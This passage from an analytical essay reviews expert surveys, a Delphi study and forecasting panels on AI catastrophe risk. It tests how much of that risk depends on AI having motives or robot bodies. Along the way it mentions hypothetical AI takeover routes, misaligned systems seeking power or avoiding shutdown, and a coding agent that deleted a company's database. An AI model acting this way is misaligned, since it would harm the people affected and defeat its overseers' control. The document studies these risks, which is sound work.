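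The same thing happens when scenarios are grouped. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each researcher's answers for the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI systems, and the median of those totals was 50%. The separate medians would have given 30% to 37.5%. The 50% figure is the right one for the typical researcher's view of misaligned AI as a whole.

That figure overstates the share of risk from takeover, and overstates the share from takeover by machines even more. Only the first two scenarios are takeovers. The third, easy-to-measure goals, is closer to structural failure. In it, people choose the targets, and institutions drift as software pursues them. The motive form of the embodiment objection would mostly not apply to this scenario, because it doesn't require AI to have aims of its own. Adding the researchers' mean estimates for the first two scenarios, which can't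 be done with medians, gives a combined share of about 30% to 36% of the risk.

Autonomous physical takeover can account for at most that 30% to 36%, plus whatever part of "other scenarios" belongs to it. Neither description specifies how the AI systems would act. A researcher who imagined robot armies and one who imagined a system working through bank accounts and hired laboratories would have put their estimates in the same two categories. The survey therefore gives a rough upper limit on the physical share but does not show how far below that limit the share is.

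### How much the researchers disagreed

The researchers disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. But 77% of the researchers gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% did so for at least two. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett compare the disagreement among researchers with a hypothetical case in which the researchers split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. In that case, the answers for each option would differ from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average. The actual average difference was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, or roughly a third to two-thirds as large.

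The researchers also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A difference between 10% and 12.5% therefore isn't meaningful, and even the 50% for misaligned AI is better read as a rough estimate.

The embodiment objection is hard to apply to "other scenarios", the category with the largest median, because nobody knows exactly what it contains. Some researchers described their alternatives in comments, but most of these had no public write-up. Without knowing the scenarios, no one can tell which causal steps they need, so there is no defensible estimate of how much of this category, about a quarter of the average answer, the objection would rule out.

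The definition of the catastrophe added more uncertainty. The questionnaire counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented had anyone built one. The surveyors later confirmed that they meant to include such cases, but conceded that the instructions hadn't made this clear. They guessed that few researchers had thought of these cases. Those who did would have had a reason to assign more probability to "other scenarios" or war, and no version of the embodiment objection applies to a catastrophe caused by too little AI.

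The scenarios also overlap, a flaw the surveyors acknowledged. For instance, a war could give influence-seeking systems a chance to gain influence, and a researcher would have had to decide which scenario to count that under. The surveyors said they would do many things differently in a second survey.

People usually go into AI safety because they already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a sample of them will overstate the total risk. This survey asked only for each scenario's share of the risk, so that bias has little effect on its results. Another bias remains, because the researchers had read the same books and essays that supplied the scenarios. Military historians or epidemiologists might have divided the risk quite differently. The 60 people who didn't reply may also have had different views.

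The answers are also six years old and predate the general use of chatbots. Sixty-nine percent of the researchers had already lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The surveyors warned that this did not necessarily mean the researchers found the argument less convincing. The scenarios' shares must add up to 100%, so this one's share could have fallen only because others had grown.

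### The Delphi study

The most recent large survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the catastrophe threshold for the last section's table. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

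For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The points on the catastrophic level are the expert's probability of catastrophe. Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or an intangible equivalent such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" future without new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

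The table shows the average answers for the five risks with the highest expected severity and for AI pursuing its own goals. For this last risk, the paper reports only that the probability fell by eight percentage points to 9% under pragmatic measures, so it was about 17% without them.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic measures |
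|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Dividing the 17% by the total of all the rows doesn't give takeover's share of the risk, because the rows overlap, as they do in the MIT taxonomy they come from. These six alone add up to 107%, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

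Someone who held all six beliefs in the table would have a 21.5% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe if every catastrophe on the list also counted as one of dangerous capabilities, 69% if the six were independent, and 100% if they never coincided. The answers can't show which figure is right, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability. They expect the outcomes to be correlated, and in MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures into one.

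The definitions of the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons development and hacking, and its definition lists malicious people, misaligned AI systems and plain failures as possible causes of the harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both, as the paper acknowledges. A system that hacks a power grid for its own ends belongs under both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals.

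The motive form of the embodiment objection would remove the part of the dangerous-capabilities figure that comes from misaligned systems, but not the part that comes from malicious people. The experts gave one number for both, so nobody can separate the two parts using the published averages.

Competitive dynamics overlap with the other categories because a race produces unsafe systems, and the harm they cause falls under other headings. One expert similarly called multi-agent risks a catalyst for other risks more than a risk of their own. Estimating both a contributing cause and the event it contributes to is legitimate, but the two estimates include the same deaths.

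### Where autonomous weapons fall

The topic closest to robots in the Delphi study is autonomous weapons, which its definitions place under weapons and cyberattacks. That category also includes malware and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Saeri and colleagues note that it ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The experts gave a single probability for the whole category, so there is no separate figure for autonomous weapons.

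The written comments suggest that the experts didn't keep to this boundary. One, writing about dangerous capabilities, estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% and gave the example of states secretly developing autonomous weapons that then threaten people far beyond the intended battlefield. If the experts' ratings reflect their comments, the same kind of weapon contributed to at least three of the 24 estimates.

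In all of these cases, people build and deploy the weapons. The definition of weapons and cyberattacks requires a person to be using the AI to do harm, which excludes machines that attack on their own initiative. Even the part of the 21% that involves robots is therefore mostly misuse and war, and neither the motive form nor the physical-action form of the objection would remove it.

Autonomous physical takeover would fall under AI pursuing its own goals, and possibly under dangerous capabilities as well. The definition of the first category mentions manipulation, deception, seeking power and self-proliferation (a system copying itself), but not machines. The experts' published comments on this risk also mostly describe harm done through computers. One expects misaligned systems to be capable of sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2030. Another cites a coding program that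 deleted a company's database and imagines the same thing happening to aviation records. This expert also imagines an AI system that controls laboratory equipment accidentally creating a virus that escapes. That last case does need physical work, but the laboratory supplies the equipment.

The paper prints only a few comments for each risk, which the researchers chose for being representative, concrete and distinct. Some experts may well have had robots in mind, but there is no sign that robots were central to how the panel thought about misaligned AI.

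The comments also show that some panel members already accepted something like the motive form. According to a summary that the experts read between rounds, some argued that AI has no true goals and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Another expert replied that this view of agency was too human-centred, because a program can carry out a harmful subtask that nobody intended, regardless of how the subtask arose. Jaeger and MIRI have the same dispute. The 17% is therefore an average over people who think AI can have dangerous goals and people who doubt it. The figure would presumably be higher among the first group alone, so 17% isn't the panel's estimate of the risk if AI can have such goals.

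### A low threshold

The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophic harm is far below extinction, the main focus of the 2020 survey, and financial losses alone can reach it. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the losses would total $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic harm even if society as a whole were thriving.

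Others thought that the world had already passed the catastrophic threshold. An expert on cyberattacks wrote that damage from attacks involving AI far exceeded the catastrophic level, which this expert took to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because estimates of current damage already exceeded the original figure. The change left the scale with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

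So part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is probably accumulated theft and disruption rather than mass death. The paper doesn't show how much, because each expert could reach the threshold by whichever kind of harm came to mind. Any form of the embodiment objection would justify only a small adjustment to that part, since financial losses don't require robots and criminals have motives to cause them.

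The mix of risks also depends on the scenario. Under pragmatic measures, the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals falls from about 17% to 9%. Five risks stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three could occur without robots or an AI system with its own aims. The experts seem to have thought that pragmatic measures would do more against misaligned AI than against economic and political trends, although the difference may arise partly because a larger risk can fall by more percentage points.

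### Who was on the panel

Experts in the Delphi study rated only the risks they said they knew about, which is reasonable because few people understand both data-centre emissions and bioweapons. As a result, a different group rated each risk in the table. The 125 people who rated AI pursuing its own goals had said they knew about that risk, and people tend to study what worries them. The gap between 17% for misaligned AI and 12.8% for false information might reflect differences between the risks or between the people who specialise in them.

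The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty, so another panel could easily put the top few rows in a different order. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%.

The way participants were recruited probably raised all the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and through referrals, and about one in five (163) took part. The other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The researchers concede that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do. Also, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

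One question avoided the problem of separate groups by asking all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of experts, power centralisation by 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance by 22.1%. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%. Except for dangerous capabilities, which mixes several causes, these are risks in which the harm comes from people pursuing their own aims or from no one's aims at all.

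These percentages do not divide the risk either. Each expert had three choices, so the percentages can add up to 300%, and a top concern is not necessarily a likely catastrophe. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by expected severity.

### Surveys of AI researchers in general

People who specialise in AI risk are a small part of the field. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers in general. Its 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

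That survey contained three versions of the question about extinction, and each respondent saw only one. Respondents who saw the general version estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. The second version differed only in naming the cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, and its median was 10%. The third added a limit of 100 years to the general wording, and its median was also 5%. The means were about 16%, 19% and 14%, respectively.

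The two results are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI and cannot be more likely than all kinds together. Different people answered the two versions, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers, not within any one person's. Psychologists have found in many other settings that people often judge a specific story more probable than the general category that contains it, because the story is easier to imagine.

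This result means that comparing the two medians can't give takeover's share of the risk, because loss of control would account for 200% of it. Even the means, which are more stable, would put the share at about 120%. The result also shows that naming a pathway can raise the probability people assign to it, which could affect every other survey here. The 2020 questionnaire named and described five scenarios but gave no such detail for "other". Given a longer list, respondents might have assigned less probability to misaligned AI even if their beliefs about the world were the same.

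AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern particular scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% said the same. In both cases, people can supply the motive and carry out the physical actions. These percentages don't convert into shares of extinction risk, because a respondent can be very concerned about a moderate harm that seems certain.

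This survey has less selection bias than the others because its invitations went to people based on their publications, not their interest in safety. About 15% responded, and they might still be more interested in the long-term future of AI than those who did not.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined the reasons for their views rather than their probability estimates. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This split is close to the one in the motive form of the objection, which suggests that many people in the field already hold that view. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

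Only 21% of Field's experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. MIRI's reply to the motive form rests on this idea. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. They might worry more if they knew the argument, but it's also possible that they hadn't read about the danger because they found it implausible. A single survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The percentages are also rough, because the sample was 111 people who chose to take part.

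A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that few of them named existential risk. This is compatible with the 5% median from AI Impacts. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still mention disinformation or job losses when asked about AI's dangers, because those seem nearer or more certain. Since naming a risk doesn't give its probability, the survey can't show whether these researchers thought takeover unlikely or thought of other risks first.

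### The leaders' survey of February 2026

The opposite kind of sample comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed the attendees in February 2026, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

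That median is five times the one from AI Impacts. The questions differed a little, but the main reason is surely who took part. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would be unlikely to make a career of working on it or to be invited to the survey. The organisers themselves say the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work.

The 25% also combines extinction with disempowerment, and the attendees' comments show that they understood the second term differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future. A third thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and expected most of the risk to come from knock-on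 effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The physical-action form of the embodiment objection would reduce these three people's estimates by very different amounts, though the same median includes all three.

The organisers didn't ask for a division of the 25%, but they asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

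The question was about changes at the margin, so the answers don't show that these leaders now think human takeover is the greater danger. A person could believe that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk and still want to move money to a smaller problem that almost nobody works on. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for another, while others asked for more of everything. The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned toward more work.

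One critic also objected that the organisers had chosen people from one school of thought and given them memos that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that the attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading any. The critic's point applies more to the resource question than to the 25%, since people had presumably settled their views on the overall risk long before.

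Even with these doubts, the answer is evidence that a group highly alarmed about AI takes human takeover seriously. The motive form would not affect this pathway, which needs no AI motives. The physical-action form would matter only if the people seizing power needed robots to replace soldiers and police who might refuse to obey, and then they could order the robots themselves.

### No survey asks about bodies

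None of these surveys asked experts how much of the risk depends on robots, or how their estimate would change if AI had no means of physical action. The five scenarios from 2020 don't specify robots, and the 24 definitions in the Delphi study don't name them. The Delphi study's closest reference is to lethal autonomous weapons, which are one example in a long list. The AI Impacts questions about extinction don't mention machines.

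A researcher who read the results of the 2020 survey described a questionnaire, then in preparation, that listed embodiment alongside deep learning and hybrid systems as ways people might build advanced AI. The answers would show whether experts expect AI to need a body to become capable, which is the subject of the competence form, but not whether a capable system needs one to cause a catastrophe.

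Robots come up in the leaders' survey only in connection with when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The organisers defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the median date given was 2033. Several attendees noticed that these jobs include builders, barbers and restaurant staff. One expected robots to be the limiting factor, and would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

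These comments suggest that the attendees had thought about the limits of software without a body and expected them to cause a short delay. In the same survey, people who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). So the survey gives little reason to think that estimates of catastrophe risk would fall much if slow progress in robotics pushed every date back by a few years.

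## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Forecasting panels survey the same people repeatedly and, where possible, ask questions whose answers can later be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a panel about AI called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about near-term politics and economics).

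*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, covered 339 experts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Many members therefore don't share the panel's median forecasts.

### Slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophe. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Panel members estimated the probability that AI would directly cause one, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The median experts' answers were:

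| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI capably assists human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The rapid scenario adds both mental and physical ability, so the eight-percentage-point gap between 2% and 10% can't be read as the risk that depends on robots. Someone who accepts the physical-action form of the embodiment objection needs an estimate for a third scenario, in which AI outthinks the best people but still can't do manual work. The panel didn't forecast that scenario. Taking away the robots would lower the 10% very little if the third scenario is almost as dangerous as the rapid one, but by eight points if it is no more dangerous than the slow one.

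The slow scenario also specifies AI progress only until 2030. A forecaster who gives a 2% risk by 2100 may expect very capable AI, with or without robots, to arrive in 2050. The 2% can therefore serve as a rough bound on the risk from AI that never gets a robotic body, but not as an estimate of it.

The Institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The Institute then divided each respondent's AI risk by their total risk. The median expert's AI share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. These shares compare AI with everything else that could kill a tenth of humanity, so they don't show how much of the AI risk comes from takeover.

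If 2% is about 30% of the total risk in the slow world, the total there is around 7%. The non-AI risk is then about 5% in both worlds. This is a rough estimate because medians don't subtract exactly, but it suggests that the experts expect rapid AI progress to add risk from AI without much changing the other risks.

In their written reasons, however, forecasters who gave AI a high share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share considered the main non-AI dangers substantial. The first group may have counted a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system, or a plague designed with a chatbot, as AI catastrophes. The motive form of the objection would not exclude either case. A 67% share from a forecaster who counted such cases could include less takeover risk than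 a 30% share from someone who counted only rogue machines.

### Smaller disasters and their causes

The same wave included a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035, with a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

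Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon.

The embodiment objection would affect little of this list. A software error needs no motive to shut down a power station, which already has its own machinery. Armies supply their own weapons and reasons for using them. Driverless vehicles have bodies and can crash without a motive. The motive form of the objection would remove only the cyberattacks that AI systems launch for their own ends.

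This order does not necessarily hold for the larger catastrophe. A coach crash can kill 50 people, but killing a tenth of humanity within five years takes something like a pandemic, a nuclear war or a famine. Deliberate weaponisation could therefore be the main cause of very large disasters even if it rarely causes small ones.

The forecasters also disagreed about whether the first would lead to the second. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds.

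Two further questions concerned harm that people cause with AI. The first was about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 after slow AI progress and $70 billion after rapid progress, and many forecasters thought deepfakes and personalised fraud would drive the increase. The second was about democracy in the ten largest economies, of which the Economist Intelligence Unit classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. After rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two or more of the other eight would join them by 2040, because AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. These are misuse and structural risks, and neither depends on autonomous robots. The authoritarian case could even become permanent disempowerment without coming near the 10% death threshold, so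 the headline catastrophe figures leave it out.

### When capable robots might arrive

Forecasters ask separately when AI will gain intellectual ability and when it will gain physical ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, its panel forecast when most panel members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement is reached, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

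That definition excludes manual work, but the rapid scenario in the catastrophe questions requires AI to excel at physical tasks too, and by 2030. The two definitions differ in other ways, but most experts on the panel probably consider the rapid scenario unlikely. Their 10% is the risk if that scenario happens, not their overall forecast.

Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of what the panel will eventually agree on for a direct forecast of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader found an error involving a question framed this way.

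Forecasts for robots themselves are more optimistic, but they concern a less demanding achievement. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, 112 people gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Their reasons included that Chinese mass manufacture is lowering prices and that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000. A cheap robot that learns from video might still be too weak or clumsy to replace a soldier or a laboratory technician.

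The number of robots needed is a further obstacle to a physical takeover. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. They point out that each robot would still have to be manufactured, whereas software can simply be copied. They estimate plausible production rates from factory construction times and the supply of components. The rapid scenario specifies what AI can do but not how many robots will be available, so a critic could accept that AI will reach human physical skill in 2030 and still doubt that there will be enough robots for a takeover.

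### The 2022 tournament

The best record of how forecasters have thought about the physical difficulty comes from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, put them in teams and gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

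| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 of the experts worked on AI, so the expert rows rest on a small group.

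The 12% and 2.13% are close to the 2026 panel's 10% and 2%, but the two groups answered different questions. The 2022 forecasters gave their own overall estimates, while the 2026 experts gave estimates for two hypothetical scenarios.

The teams' explanations show that many forecasters had already allowed for something like the embodiment objection. One team called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against extinction. Others pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI system trying to avoid shutdown would have little reason to hunt them down. One team expected the world's armed forces to attack an AI that was trying to take control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories. Another argument, close to the motive form, was that AI systems would have no ill intent.

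The superforecasters had already considered the difficulty of physical action, so applying the physical-action form of the objection to their 0.38% would discount some of the risk twice. The objection could still lower the figure if they had given that difficulty too little weight. The same applies to the motive form, although the summaries don't show how much either argument changed anyone's estimate.

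The routes on the other side of the argument were nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Conventional robots played a small part. One team discussed "slaughterbots", small drones that kill people, but noted that existing explosives can do the same to an area and that tiny drones may be easy to shoot down. Another team doubted the bioweapon route because a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory experimentation and because AI might need the cooperation of the people it meant to kill, though a person trying to start a plague would not face the second obstacle.

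Reaching the last isolated survivors may well take machines that can search a jungle, but killing the first tenth of humanity does not, so the difficulty matters much more for extinction than for catastrophe. The superforecasters' probability of extinction is 18% of their probability of catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs.

After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. This assumption raised the median superforecaster's estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. Artificial general intelligence here meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. Full substitution includes bricklaying and nursing, so the increase combines the effects of physical and mental ability, as the 2026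 scenarios do. The follow-up question also covered extinction from any cause, so part of the 1% may be unrelated to AI.

### Engineered pandemics

The tournament produced no separate estimate for misuse, but it did produce estimates for engineered pathogens. The Institute's funders worried that discussing these pathogens in detail might help an attacker, so the Institute left the question out of the main tournament and asked it once afterwards. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction.

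These estimates include pathogens that people make without AI, so they give only an upper limit on how much AI risk comes from engineered pandemics. If every one of those plagues involved AI, and the superforecasters had counted them all in their AI estimate, they would make up 38% of the 2.13% risk of an AI catastrophe and less than 3% of the 0.38% risk of AI extinction. Engineered pandemics could therefore be a large part of the catastrophe risk but almost none of the extinction risk. The 38% would also include any plague that AI released on its own initiative, so it overstates the part that people cause deliberately.

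As with other kinds of misuse, only the version of the objection that concerns competence could lower the part of the estimate that covers deliberate misuse. The 0.8% estimate is not current, because the 2022 forecasters had not seen what later AI models could do in biology.

### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

The tournament's participants still disagreed widely at the end, so the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

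This exercise defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people comfortable but powerless would not count. The estimates therefore depend more on physical destruction than ones that include disempowerment would.

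The two groups disagree less about longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some of the sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Those sceptics seem to doubt that it will happen soon more than they doubt that it can happen at all. The motive form, as Jaeger states it, would have to permanently rule out takeover by present kinds of AI, so a sceptic who merely expects slow progress has not accepted it. Doubt about robots fits the sceptics' position better, because a shortage of robots might delay a physical takeover past 2100 without preventing it.

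The objection would also lower the two groups' estimates by very different amounts. If takeover made up half of each estimate and the objection removed all of it, the concerned group's estimate would fall by ten percentage points and the sceptics' by 0.06.

### The Metaculus questions on causes

Metaculus comes closer to dividing catastrophe by cause. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters predict the cause of any global catastrophe, defined as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. In June 2026, 468 forecasters collectively estimated a 25% chance that, if such a catastrophe occurs, the cause will be "an artificial intelligence failure-mode".

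The figure on Metaculus fell from 36.9% (range 15% to 75%) with 380 forecasters to 28% (range 13% to 54%) with 410. As with the superintelligence scenario in the 2020 survey, a falling share doesn't show that people have become less worried about AI, since they may have become more worried about other causes.

The latest figure is surprisingly close to two others. The 2022 superforecasters put the total risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05% and the risk from AI at 2.13%, which is 24% of the total. The 2026 experts attributed about 30% of the total to AI in the slow scenario. Outside the rapid scenario, three differently chosen groups therefore attribute about a quarter to a third of the risk to AI, though they may not have meant the same thing by AI risk. "Failure-mode" suggests a malfunctioning or misaligned system, and a terrorist's AI-designed virus might fit better under biological catastrophe,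 for which the series has separate questions.

Metaculus also has a separate question on nanotechnology, which 182 forecasters gave a 2% chance of being the cause. A catastrophe in which an AI system built destructive nanomachines could fall under either heading, but moving all of the 2% to AI would raise AI's share only to 27%.

Another question in the series is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The combined answer on Metaculus was once 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%, and had fallen to 30% by September 2025. The corresponding figure for a biological catastrophe was 7%. Forecasters weren't asked why they think an AI catastrophe is much more likely to kill nearly everyone than a biological one, but perhaps it is because a hostile system could keep pursuing survivors, which a virus can't do. If so, physical reach matters most in this part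 of the estimate.

Multiplying a cause's share of catastrophe risk by the chance of any catastrophe gives the probability of a catastrophe from that cause. In about October 2024, Metaculus showed a 30% chance that the population would fall by a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 37% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The product is 11%, close to the tournament experts' 12%. At least one published model of AI risk uses Metaculus figures like these as inputs. The calculation is imprecise because different people answer each question. A commenter on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* also noted that more than one catastrophe could happen before 2100, so the separate probabilities for each cause can overlap.

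*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) used the same extinction threshold as the tournament. The 76 Metaculus users who answered put the probability at 2%, between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts.

### What accuracy on short questions can prove

The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their skill over periods far shorter than the 26,000-plus days left until 2100. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

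The tournament offers a more direct test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The results give no good reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

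Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. The largest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%. A forecaster whose low risk estimate depended on slow progress in reasoning should probably raise that estimate.

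But all four tests were of software. In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about physical technologies. They expected equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but it captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen from renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than they had predicted. Robots need both good software and large factories, so forecasters could err in either direction about them. These results are too few to settle how quickly robots will spread, but they are a reason not to assume that forecasters who underestimated chatbots have also underestimated robots.

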